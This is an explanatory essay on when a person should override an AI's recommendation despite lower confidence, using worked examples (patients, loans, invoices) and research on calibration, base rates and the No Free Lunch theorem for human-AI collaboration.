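# When a Less Confident Human Should Still Override a More Confident AI

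## What do the two confidence scores measure?

When AI systems advise people on questions such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will default, they often report a confidence score with each answer. The score is a number, such as 90%, for how likely the answer is to be correct. The person receiving the advice usually has their own view and some degree of confidence in it. When the two disagree, the person can follow the AI's recommendation or override it, which means acting against the recommendation after seeing it.

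When a human and an AI disagree, a common rule is to follow whichever is more confident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, describe this confidence-gap rule as the ideal way to combine the two, provided that both report accurate confidence, and they used it in one arm of an experiment as the "highest confidence rule". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that a related method, combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence, was better for checking facts in AI output than relying on either alone. But the confidence-gap rule can pick the wrong answer even when both scores are perfectly accurate, as a made-up case with round numbers can show.

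### A thousand patients

An AI gives each of 1,000 patients a 90% chance of having a disease, and 900 of them have it. A doctor then examines the same patients for a bedside sign that the AI never receives. The sign is present in 60 of the 100 healthy patients and in 40 of the 900 ill ones.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Sign absent | 860 | 40 | 900 | 95.6% |
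| All patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

For a patient with the sign, the AI is 90% sure of "ill" and the doctor is 60% sure of "healthy", so under the confidence-gap rule, the AI's diagnosis stands. Following the AI for everyone produces 900 correct diagnoses. If the doctor instead overrides it for the 100 patients with the sign, 60 healthy people who would have been misdiagnosed are diagnosed correctly, and 40 ill people who would have been diagnosed correctly are misdiagnosed, which raises the total to 920.

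In forty of those hundred overrides, a hesitant human wrongly overrules a confident machine. The policy is still the better one, but you can only see that by counting all hundred.

Both scores are reported correctly. A confidence score is a probability *given certain information*, and the AI and the doctor have different information. The AI's 90% describes 1,000 patients it cannot tell apart, while the doctor's 60% describes the 100 of them who have the sign. The AI's figure is an average over those 100 patients, who have a 40% chance of being ill, and the other 900, who have a 95.6% chance.

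### Calibration and private information

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) write X for the features that the model sees, such as a scan or a set of lab values, and V for further features, some of which only the person may see. Y is the outcome, 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The part of V that matters for overrides is private information, which is anything the person knows that helps predict Y and plays no part in the model's score. At best, an AI can report P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of illness given what it sees. Someone who has both kinds of information can aim for P(Y = 1 | X, V). For a patient with the sign, P(Y = 1 | X) is 0.90 and P(Y = 1 | X, V) is 0.40.

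A confidence score is calibrated if it matches frequencies, so that 90% of the cases given a score of 90% turn out as predicted. People tend to assume calibration means more than this. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of sorting cases into groups. A calibrated predictor gives each case the average rate of its group. At one extreme, there is a single group, and every case gets the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among all cases. At the other extreme, each distinct set of features X forms its own group, and the score is the best that anyone could compute from X. Both predictors are calibrated, but a person who sees V can predict better than even the second one, because V can differ between cases that have the same X.

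*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game that the same two researchers ran with about 700 people, which illustrates the split. In each round, a computer draws one card from a pile of 65, and the participant guesses whether it is red or black. The participant sees 21 cards from the pile, states a confidence, then sees the AI's confidence and may revise. In the main version, the AI is designed to be perfectly calibrated. It gives each score to two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the score implies and one with fewer, so the score is right on average but wrong for every individual pile. The researchers estimate that the AI in effect has information about 13 cards, fewer than the participant sees.

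Calibration also differs from the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, which Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AI shows no such sensitivity among the thousand patients, because its 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones all have the same 90% score. Developers can often repair poor calibration by rescaling the scores, but improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training. Rescaling would not help with the thousand patients, because the 90% is already correct and a rescaled score would still give no sign of which answers are wrong.

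### Before and after seeing the AI's answer

The doctor's 60% is ambiguous because a person who takes advice from an AI has two confidences, one before seeing the AI's answer and one after weighing it, and the two can differ widely. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use "human confidence" to mean the earlier one. The doctor's 60% is a frequency among patients to whom the AI gave 90%, so it is a correct later judgment. The doctor's earlier confidence would depend on which other patients come to the clinic.

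Suppose the clinic has another 1,000 patients, the AI gives each of them a 10% chance of the disease, and 100 of them have it. Half of all 2,000 patients are then ill, a base rate of 50%. Suppose also that the sign is as common among the ill patients in this group as among those in the first thousand, and likewise for the healthy patients. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1.

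- The sign appears in 60% of healthy patients and 4.4% of ill ones, so it is 13.5 times as common among the healthy. The base rate gives even odds. A doctor who has seen the sign, and has not yet seen the AI's answer, should put the odds of "healthy" at 13.5 to 1, or 93%.
- The AI then reports 90% for "ill", which is 9 to 1 the other way. Dividing 13.5 by 9 leaves odds of 1.5 to 1 for "healthy", or 60%.

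(Simple division works here because the base rate is even and the sign is equally informative whatever the AI's score.)

The same doctor, looking at the same patient, is 93% sure before seeing the AI's score and 60% sure after. The confidence-gap rule correctly picks the doctor's diagnosis if it uses the first number. If it uses the second, it picks the AI's diagnosis, which is more likely than not to be wrong. The 60% already takes the AI's 90% into account, so comparing the two counts the AI's evidence twice. If the clinic had only the first thousand patients, the base rate would be 90% and the AI's score would add no new information. The doctor would then be 60% sure both before and after seeing it, and the rule would fail with either number.

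The larger clinic also shows complementarity, where human and AI together do better than either alone. The AI alone diagnoses 1,800 of the 2,000 patients correctly. A doctor who relies only on the sign gets roughly 1,556 right, and a doctor who weighs both gets 1,820 right. A single diagnosis could not have shown this, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the same point in general, that complementarity should be established once outcomes are known.

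If the person's later judgment is calibrated and uses everything that the AI used, the person should follow it, because it already includes any information in the AI's score. A doctor who ends up 60% confident that a patient is healthy should act on that judgment, however confident the AI was, as long as the two kinds of error are equally bad. But the doctor's 60% must be calibrated among the patients to whom the AI gave 90%, not just on average over all patients.

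An ideal reasoner can't expect to do worse by seeing the AI's answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a piece of information as how much it reduces expected loss when someone makes the best possible use of it. That value is never negative, because the person can always ignore the information.

### How far real judgments fall short

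People often misjudge probabilities, even before any AI is involved. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. Nearly half of their first answers were near-certain (10% or below, or 90% or above), but they were right only about 70% of the time overall. On the average curve that the researchers fitted, a stated 95% corresponded to a true rate of roughly 70%. Professional training does not guarantee good estimates. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* covers 414 doctors, whose median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 10%, in a case where the evidence supported 0.2%. Knowing more about a case does not always help either. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a study in which the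 psychologist Oskamp gave clinicians increasing amounts of information about one patient. Their confidence rose substantially but their accuracy rose only modestly, which is a reason to be wary of overriding an AI because of an extra detail.

AI confidence scores can be unreliable too. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading language models how confident they were in their answers, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Both companies have since released newer models. The answers a language model gives with 90% confidence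 may therefore not be right 90% of the time, and the person comparing scores can't tell from the number alone.

The evidence is most discouraging about people's later judgment, which would settle everything if it were sound. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) uses 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and then judged again. Under the usual rule of probability, a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A factor of 4 raises a belief of 50% to 80%, but a belief of 2% only to about 7.5%. The participants instead moved furthest when the AI contradicted a near-certain first view, and less when they had started in the middle. They did not know exactly how the AI produced its recommendations, so there is no single right answer for how far they should have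 moved. One reading is that many of the near-certain first answers came from people who were not nearly certain.

Radiologists are the closest real counterpart to the doctor with the bedside sign. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with an AI's predictions. The history improved their diagnoses, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading although both drew on the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues show that the second error alone can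 make an informative AI harmful. The amount of harm depends on the information overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person has already taken into account.

Other experiments show the same shortfall. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but their own accuracy after seeing its answer was 49.8%. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt an AI answer that conflicted with theirs. In all four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed in their earlier paper, people's confidence after advice separated the two outcomes better than their initial confidence did, but it did better than the AI's confidence score in only one. Overrides outside the laboratory also have a mostly poor record.

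Working with an AI can shift a person's confidence even when it is recorded before they see the AI's answer, so leaving a formula to weigh the two scores does not remove the AI's influence. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 270 people predicted strangers' incomes, first alone, then alongside an AI with an average confidence of about 80%, then alone again. In the middle stage, they answered each question before seeing the AI's answer, but their average confidence still drifted towards 80%. Some of the drift lasted into the final stage. Their accuracy did not change. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence level made their calibration worse. After a few dozen rounds, a score recorded before the person sees the AI's answer therefore reflects some of the AI's confidence without reflecting its evidence about the case.

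The doctor in the example also has the advantage of knowing for certain that the AI never receives the sign. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, cite interviews in which workers at a child-maltreatment hotline, who hear things on the phone that no database holds, said they were unsure what information their risk model had. Someone in that position cannot tell whether the AI's 90% already accounts for their reason for overriding it.

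## When is it right to follow whoever is more confident?

The confidence-gap rule comes from research on pairs of people. Koriat (2012), a psychologist, proposed a version called "maximum-confidence slating". Two people answer the same questions separately, without talking, and on each question the pair adopts the answer of whoever was more confident. The pair can be more accurate than either member. *Does interaction matter?* adds that such a rule would avoid the self-centred biases that can spoil a discussion, and that jurors, doctors or investors could easily use it. A short calculation shows why the rule works and under what conditions.

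### Deriving the rule

Suppose a lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay. The AI is 90% sure of "yes". A loan officer, who has not yet seen the AI's answer, is 60% sure of "no". The confidence-gap rule is certain to pick the better answer under four conditions:

1. Both parties are calibrated.
2. Their evidence is independent given the outcome. Among borrowers who repay, what the AI has seen gives no hint of what the officer has seen, and the same holds among borrowers who default.
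3. The base rate is 50%, so half of all borrowers repay.
4. Both errors (lending to someone who defaults, refusing someone who would have repaid) cost the same.

Before anyone looks at the borrower, the odds of repayment are 1 to 1, the base rate. Evidence multiplies those odds by a factor equal to how many times more common the evidence is among borrowers who repay than among those who default. Because the odds start at 1, a calibrated party's odds after seeing the evidence equal the factor. The AI's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so its evidence has a factor of 9. The officer's 60% for "no" is 40% for "yes", or odds of 2 to 3, so the officer's evidence has a factor of two-thirds. Because the two parties' evidence is independent, we can multiply 9 by two-thirds to get combined odds of 6 to 1 for "yes", or about 86%.

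The officer's doubts lower the probability from 90% to 86% but don't change the answer. More generally, if the AI has odds of *a* for its answer and the person has odds of *h* for the opposite answer, the combined odds for the AI's answer are *a*/*h*. This is above 1 exactly when *a* is larger than *h*, so the more confident party always has the more likely answer. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the more likely answer is also the better one to act on.

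*Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* proves that multiplying the odds works for any number of people, but the confidence-gap rule can fail when there are more than two. If two officers with independent evidence are each 80% sure of "no", their combined odds of 16 to 1 outweigh the AI's 9 to 1 for "yes", even though the AI is the most confident of the three.

Image recognition comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, and the same arithmetic works well there. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) combined an image classifier's calibrated probabilities with one person's label. The people gave no confidence scores, so the researchers estimated their reliability from how often people gave each label to each kind of image. On one set of images, the classifier was wrong 6.1% of the time,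 the person 4.6% and the combination 2.9%. On a harder set, the error rates were 11.1%, 10.0% and 6.6%. In both sets, the person's errors were only weakly related to the classifier's, which is close to the second condition. The classifiers were small by current standards and about as accurate as the people.

### How much calibration the rule needs

The rule can still work with some miscalibration, because it only needs to find the right side of 50%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, compare several formulas for combining two probabilities and prove that three of the most common always agree on which side of 50% the result falls. For the borrower, all three favour "yes": averaging the two probabilities gives 65%, multiplying the odds gives 86%, and taking the square root of that product (geometric pooling) gives 71%. The differences matter when one kind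 of error is worse than the other. A lender who needs to be 75% sure of repayment would refuse the loan under averaging or geometric pooling, but grant it under multiplied odds.

Geometric pooling is exactly right when two parties exaggerate in the same way, for example when each reports odds of 16 to 1 but the evidence justifies 4 to 1. It picks the same winner as the confidence-gap rule, so shared overconfidence does not harm the choice between the two parties. Overconfidence on only one side can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the AI reports odds of 9 to 1 (90%) for "yes" when its evidence justifies 3 to 1, and a calibrated officer is 80% sure of "no", which is 4 to 1. The confidence-gap rule picks the AI, but the correct combined odds are 4 to 3 for "no".

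Kerrigan and colleagues saw the effect of such lopsided confidence in their image experiments when they made the classifier more or less confident without changing its answers. Raising its confidence moved the error rate of the person and classifier combined towards the classifier's own, and lowering it moved the rate towards the person's. The combination did better when the classifier was well calibrated.

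Confidence is harder to use when it is sound on most questions but misleading on a recognisable few. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, found that choosing the more confident answer beat the better member of a pair on questions that most people got right, but did worse on questions that most people got wrong. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* explains that people are confident when most of the cues they think of point the same way. Confidence is therefore a good sign when those cues are mostly sound, but when they are mostly misleading, the most confident people are also the most likely to be wrong. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that people in pairs go on trusting each other's confidence on such questions and can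 end up worse off than they would have been alone.

### Changing only the base rate

Now suppose that 95% of the lender's borrowers repay. The AI's answer is still "yes" with 90% confidence, and the officer's is still "no" with 60% confidence. Both are still calibrated, and their evidence is still independent. The probability of repayment is now about 24%, so the less confident officer is more likely to be right.

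Both scores already include the base rate. Multiplying them counts it twice, so we have to divide by the base-rate odds once:

combined odds = (AI's odds × person's odds) ÷ base-rate odds

At a base rate of 50%, the base-rate odds are 1 to 1, so dividing by them changes nothing. At 95%, they are 19 to 1, and dividing 6 by 19 gives odds of 0.32, or a probability of 24%.

| Share of borrowers who repay | Base-rate odds | Combined odds of repayment | Probability of repayment | Who is right, more often than not |
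|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 24 | 96% | AI |
| 50% | 1 | 6 | 86% | AI |
| 80% | 4 | 1.5 | 60% | AI |
| 90% | 9 | 0.67 | 40% | Officer |
| 95% | 19 | 0.32 | 24% | Officer |

The answer changes at a base rate of about 86%, where the base-rate odds equal 6. (The 90% row has the same numbers as the clinic with a thousand patients.)

It helps to compare each estimate with the starting point, a 95% probability of repayment before anyone looks at this borrower. The AI lowers that to 90%, which roughly halves the odds, so whatever it saw was mildly bad news. The officer lowers it to 40%, which divides the odds by more than 28 and takes very bad news. Both found reasons to doubt this borrower, and the officer found much stronger ones. The AI's 90% is evidence against the loan because it is below the starting point, even though it still means repayment is likely.

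A quick check is to multiply the person's odds by the base-rate odds of the AI's answer and see whether the result exceeds the AI's odds. Here the officer's 1.5 times 19 is 28.5, well above the AI's 9. The correction favours whoever gives the unusual answer, which is sometimes the AI. If the officer were 90% sure of repayment and the AI 60% sure of default, the AI would be right more often, and the officer would have the same 24% chance of being right that the AI has here.

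*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) derives the same formula in a more general setting, as the correct way to combine reports based on independent observations and a shared starting point. Tammet and colleagues also tested it in a simulation with a base rate of 30%. Multiplying the odds gave the wrong probabilities, and dividing once by the base-rate odds corrected them. They point out that the division does not correct for evidence the two parties share, which can make the rule's results wrong even at a base rate of 50%.

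All of this assumes that the officer's 60% takes the base rate into account. Suppose instead that the officer forgot that 95% of borrowers repay, started from 50%, found mildly bad news and arrived at "60% no". The officer's evidence then has a factor of only two-thirds. Applied to the AI's 9 to 1, which does include the base rate, it gives 6 to 1 for repayment, so the AI is right. Two officers can therefore report the same 60% about the same borrower, but only the one who included the base rate is calibrated and should override the AI. The family physicians' estimates in the breast cancer case suggest that people do make this mistake. One way to check for it before relying on the correction is to ask the officer how likely a typical borrower is to repay. An answer near 50% would mean that the officer's 60% leaves out the base rate.

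The base rate must also be the one for the borrowers now applying, which may not be the one in the AI's training data.

### The switch point

Li and Steyvers consider a person who already has an answer and sees the AI give a different one. The person should switch when the AI's confidence reaches what they call the switch point, the level at which the AI's actual accuracy equals the person's confidence. Suppose the person is 70% sure. If the AI is calibrated, the switch point is 70%, and the person is following the confidence-gap rule. If the AI is overconfident, so that the answers it gives with 85% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the person should switch only when the AI's confidence reaches 85%.

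A person who knows how often an AI is right at each confidence score can correct for its miscalibration, but they cannot correct for low metacognitive sensitivity. Sensitivity measures how well the AI's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.50 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. Li and Steyvers tested how much sensitivity matters with 110 people, who watched coloured dots scroll past for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. Each person then saw the answer and confidence score of one of five AI assistants and could revise their own answer.

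| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The first four assistants were equally accurate, but people gained 11 points more from the one with the most informative scores than from the one with the least informative. The fifth was less accurate than the others but as useful as the best of them. This can happen because, if an AI's high scores always marked its right answers, people could accept those and rely on themselves for the rest. With an AI that is right 66% of the time and people who are right 53% of the time, the final answers would be right 66% plus 53% of the remaining 34% of the time, or 84%. The same calculation gives 81% for the fifth assistant. The participants fell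 slightly short of both figures.

The experiment's conditions favoured the confidence-gap rule. The computer chose the most common colour at random, so no answer was more likely at the outset, and people saw the correct answer after each of 100 rounds, which gave them a chance to learn how reliable the AI's scores were. When some answers are much more common than others, the switch point should depend on the AI's accuracy *in cases where this person disagrees with it*. At the lender where 95% of borrowers repay, those to whom the AI gives a 90% chance of repaying do so 90% of the time. But when the officer rates those borrowers 60% likely to default, only 24% repay.

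Some AI systems give an answer without a confidence score. For this case, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives a cutoff for the person's own confidence, below which they should follow the AI. The cutoff falls if evaluators can see when the person followed the AI and mark them down for it, because it is then in the person's own interest to keep some answers that the AI would have improved.

### A test across many kinds of question

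Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried confidence-based combination on a much wider range of questions. They started with 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long reading passages, fact-finding and transcripts in which an AI assistant may or may not be deceiving someone, then dropped one source on which the AI was almost always right. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer and the average confidence behind it. At least three people from a pool of 420 also answered each question and rated their confidence, and they could search the internet. The researchers used 40% of the questions to rescale both sets of confidence scores to match how often answers were correct and to choose cutoffs, then tested the combination on the remaining 952.

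On those 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the human group's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best methods of combining their answers were right 69.3% of the time. One of these used the human answer only if the AI's score was below a cutoff and the human score was at least as high as the AI's. The gain over the AI alone was four questions, three of them from the fact-finding set. The study had an estimated 5% probability of detecting a gain of this size, so it was too small to distinguish the gain from chance.

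The gain was small because the methods left 93 to 99% of questions to the AI. Xu and colleagues give three reasons. First, the AI was so much more accurate that handing a question to people rarely helped. Second, many of the questions it got wrong were also hard for people, who were right when the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, though a method that always chose correctly between them could still have added almost nine points. Third, the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception transcripts it was no better than chance, with a sensitivity of about 0.50. In one set of these transcripts, the AI was right only 59% of the time but remained highly confident.

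When the AI is far more accurate than the human and both are calibrated, following the confidence-gap rule means leaving nearly everything to the AI, so I would not read this as a failure of the rule.

The rule without cutoffs was tested only on 122 questions where the AI was least confident. The AI's lead nearly disappeared on these questions, where it scored 37.7% and people scored 35.2%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 53.3%. The method that combined a cutoff with a comparison of scores reached 41.8%. This was a larger gain than on the full set, but it was still not statistically significant for majority answers.

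An earlier fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues fits the same pattern. According to Xu and colleagues, the AI scored 87.7%, people scored 80.6%, and the two combined scored 89.3%. The AI led people by about 7 points, and combining them added 1.6 points to the AI's score. The people in the newer study were not specialists, and experts might have had more to add on the science questions. But GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably leave non-specialists with even less to correct.

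People who can judge the content of an answer may not need to compare confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) looks at teams that revised their answers to questions after seeing suggestions from two AI systems. Where the suggestions conflicted with each other or with the team's first answer, and at least one candidate answer was correct, teams were right 90.9% of the time when they chose by their own knowledge of the subject. They were right 54.5% of the time when they went by confidence alone. Teams made only 3.6% of the choices by confidence alone, and may have done so mainly when they knew nothing about the subject, so some of the difference probably comes from the questions rather than the method.

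## Why can two calibrated scores still pick the wrong answer?

For the thousand patients, following whoever was more confident gave 900 correct diagnoses, the same as the AI alone and 20 fewer than the doctor. The confidence-gap rule can also do worse than either party alone when their evidence is not independent, even if both are calibrated and both kinds of error are equally bad.

### 130 invoices

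Suppose a company checks invoices for fraud before paying them. An AI reads the invoice, and a clerk looks up the bank account that would receive the money. Each can tell only whether the supplier seems to be large or small, the AI from the letterhead and the clerk from the name on the account. Each gives the invoice a 90% chance of being genuine if the supplier seems large and a 40% chance if it seems small. (The numbers are made up.)

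| AI's score for "genuine" | Clerk's score for "genuine" | Invoices | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 40% | 40% | 20 | 12 |

The AI and the clerk are both calibrated. The AI gives 100 invoices a 90% chance of being genuine, and 90 of them are. It gives another 30 invoices a 40% chance, and 12 of them are genuine. The clerk's totals are the same. A 40% chance that an invoice is genuine means 60% confidence that it is fraudulent, so whenever the two disagree, the one who favours paying is more confident, at 90% against 60%.

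| Whom the company follows | Right when they disagree (of 20) | Right when both say 90% (of 90) | Right when both say 40% (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the AI | 10 | 90 | 8 | 108 |
| Always the clerk | 10 | 90 | 8 | 108 |
| Whoever is more confident | 0 | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Whoever is less confident | 20 | 90 | 8 | 118 |

Under the confidence-gap rule, the company pays all 20 invoices on which the AI and the clerk disagree, and all 20 are fraudulent. A large supplier's letterhead with a small supplier's bank account suggests that someone has swapped the payment details, but neither the AI nor the clerk can see this mismatch alone. The AI's 90% is an average over 100 invoices, which the clerk's score splits into 90 genuine and 10 fraudulent ones.

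Correcting for the base rate does not help. Of the 130 invoices, 102 are genuine, so the base-rate odds are about 3.6 to 1. Multiplying the two parties' odds and dividing by the base-rate odds gives a 62% chance that a mismatched invoice is genuine, although none are. This rule also fails when the base rate is exactly 50%, as it is if we add a mirror image of the table: another 130 invoices with every outcome reversed and scores of 10% and 60% in place of 90% and 40%. Both parties are still calibrated on the combined 260 invoices, but the rule gets 196 right, while either party alone gets 216.

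In the example, the two parties' evidence is not independent given the outcome. Each party gives a score of 90% to 10 of the 28 fraudulent invoices in the original table. If their evidence were independent, three or four of the 28 would get 90% from both parties, but none does.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

A different formula for combining the scores would do better on these invoices, but it would fail on others. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider every fixed rule that turns calibrated scores into a yes-or-no answer. They call a rule reliable if, whatever the cases, it is at least as accurate as the *less* accurate party. This is a low bar, since someone who tossed a coin to decide whom to follow would meet it on average. The theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when another party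 is certain. (If the favoured party's score is exactly 50%, the rule must break the tie the same way every time.)

The theorem rules out a guarantee for the confidence-gap rule, averaging the two probabilities, and following the less confident party. With more than two parties, it also rules out a guarantee for a majority vote.

The proof is a recipe for building a set of cases on which a given rule fails. Take the confidence-gap rule and a pair of scores where it goes against the clerk, such as 90% from the AI and 40% from the clerk. The rule's answer there is "genuine", so make three invoices with those scores and let all three be fraudulent. These are the traps. Now add genuine invoices that look like traps to one party, until that party's score is calibrated:

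| | Invoices | Truth | AI's score | Clerk's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traps | 3 | Fraudulent | 90% | 40% |
| Look like traps to the AI | 27 | Genuine | 90% | 100% |
| Look like traps to the clerk | 2 | Genuine | 100% | 40% |

The AI gives 90% to 30 invoices, of which 27 are genuine. The clerk gives 40% to five, of which two are genuine. Under the confidence-gap rule, the company pays all 32 invoices and is right about 29, the same as if it followed the AI. The clerk is right about 30, because she rejects the three that are not genuine and wrongly rejects only two that are.

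On the first 32 invoices, the rule is right less often than the clerk and as often as the AI. Swapping their roles gives another 32 invoices, on which the rule is right less often than the AI and as often as the clerk. Over all 64, each party alone is right about 59 and the rule is right about 58.

The same steps work for any rule that does not always follow one party. Such a rule must go against each party at some combination of scores, and that combination can serve as the trap. The party that the rule goes against is right about the traps and wrong about their look-alikes. The traps outnumber the look-alikes, because otherwise that party's calibrated score would favour the other answer. That party is therefore right more often than the rule, and the other party is right at least as often as the rule. Combining the sets of cases built this way for each party keeps every party calibrated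 and makes the rule less accurate than all of them.

### When one party is certain

Two calibrated scores can pick the wrong answer only when both leave some room for error. If a calibrated clerk gives an invoice a 0% chance of being genuine, every invoice with that score is fraudulent, whatever the AI has seen. At 5%, one in 20 is genuine, and those could be the invoices on which the AI disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest one form of collaboration that is always safe, which is to follow the same party by default and let the other step in only to correct mistakes it is certain about.

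The exception applies only to people who are always right when they feel certain. It doesn't cover the novices who judged images of blood cells, who were often near-certain and often wrong.

Requiring near-certainty still limits how many correct answers are lost to overrides. Suppose a calibrated clerk overrides the AI only when at least 99% sure, and is that sure about 1,000 invoices. The clerk is wrong about at most 10 of them, so the overrides can replace at most 10 correct answers with wrong ones. In the worst case, the AI already agrees with the clerk about the other 990, so every override is a mistake. With a 60% threshold, up to 400 correct answers could be lost.

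The theorem concerns yes-or-no answers. Peng and colleagues note that the result is different for someone who only has to report a probability. If the penalty is the squared distance between the reported probability and the truth, the average of two probabilities never does worse than the worse of the two. For the original 130 invoices, the total penalty is 16.2 for either party alone and about 15 for the average. The average for a mismatched invoice is 65%, which is closer to the truth than 90% but still on the wrong side of 50%. Averaging therefore improves the forecast, but the company still pays 20 fraudulent invoices.

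### Independence or a joint record

When a method of combining judgments comes with a guarantee, the guarantee relies on something besides calibration, which Peng and colleagues trace to two sources. One is independence. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, for example, shows that a majority of jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more often than not and they err independently. But a person and an AI often look at the same evidence, so usually nobody can ensure that they judge independently.

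Nalisnick and colleagues tested Kerrigan and colleagues' method of combining a person's judgment with an image classifier's, which assumes the two are independent. They varied how well calibrated the classifier was. On pictures of everyday objects, which people and classifier both saw, the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. On images of skin lesions, the researchers used other models in place of the person. The best-calibrated classifier gave the most accurate combination when the stand-in saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but the worst-calibrated one did when the stand-in was a copy of the classifier itself. Counting the same evidence twice makes the combined result too confident, and a classifier whose poor calibration makes it underconfident can offset this.

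In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who ignores the overlap between their evidence and the AI's still gains from the AI if less than half of the AI's evidence is already in their own judgment. Beyond half, the AI helps only if its evidence is strong enough relative to the person's.

The other source is a record of past cases that includes both parties' scores and the outcome. Anyone who kept such a record of the 130 invoices would notice that mismatches are always fraudulent, and that 12 of the 20 invoices that both parties scored at 40% were genuine, so it is better to pay all 20. A company that used both facts would be right about 122 invoices, more than under any policy in the earlier table. A later section covers methods that learn from joint data in this way.

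A joint record is less useful to a system that has to assign each case to the person or the AI before the person has looked at it. Nalisnick and colleagues show that such a system must be able to identify which cases each handles better. If the answer depends on something only the person can see, the system generally can't identify those cases, however much data it has.

Sometimes there is no record of outcomes, as when a scientist asks a language model which of several untried experiments will work. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who forecasts a number without knowing how accurate the AI is. The person can easily collect many AI forecasts and learn how they relate to their own. In the proposed method, the person removes the part of the AI's forecast that their own forecast already predicts, then adjusts their forecast slightly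 in the direction of what remains.

Byun and Wilder prove that this reduces the person's average squared error under two conditions. The AI's forecasts must have a known minimum relationship with the truth, and the AI's errors must not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If they do, a guarantee is possible only when the person's forecasts are noisy enough. For example, if half the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, the covariance between the two sets of errors (how strongly they move together) must be less than half the covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth.

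On real forecasting and social science questions, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models tended to go in the same direction. Asking the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it. So a person without a record of outcomes is often in the harder of the two positions, where relying on the AI makes sense mainly because the person's own forecasts are poor.

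### Why a higher AI score can be worse news

Most people would expect an invoice to be more likely to be genuine when the AI's score for "genuine" is higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call a decision policy monotone if it fits this expectation. Someone with a monotone policy who would pay an invoice at one pair of scores would also pay it if one score were higher and the other no lower. The researchers consider this part of using confidence scores rationally.

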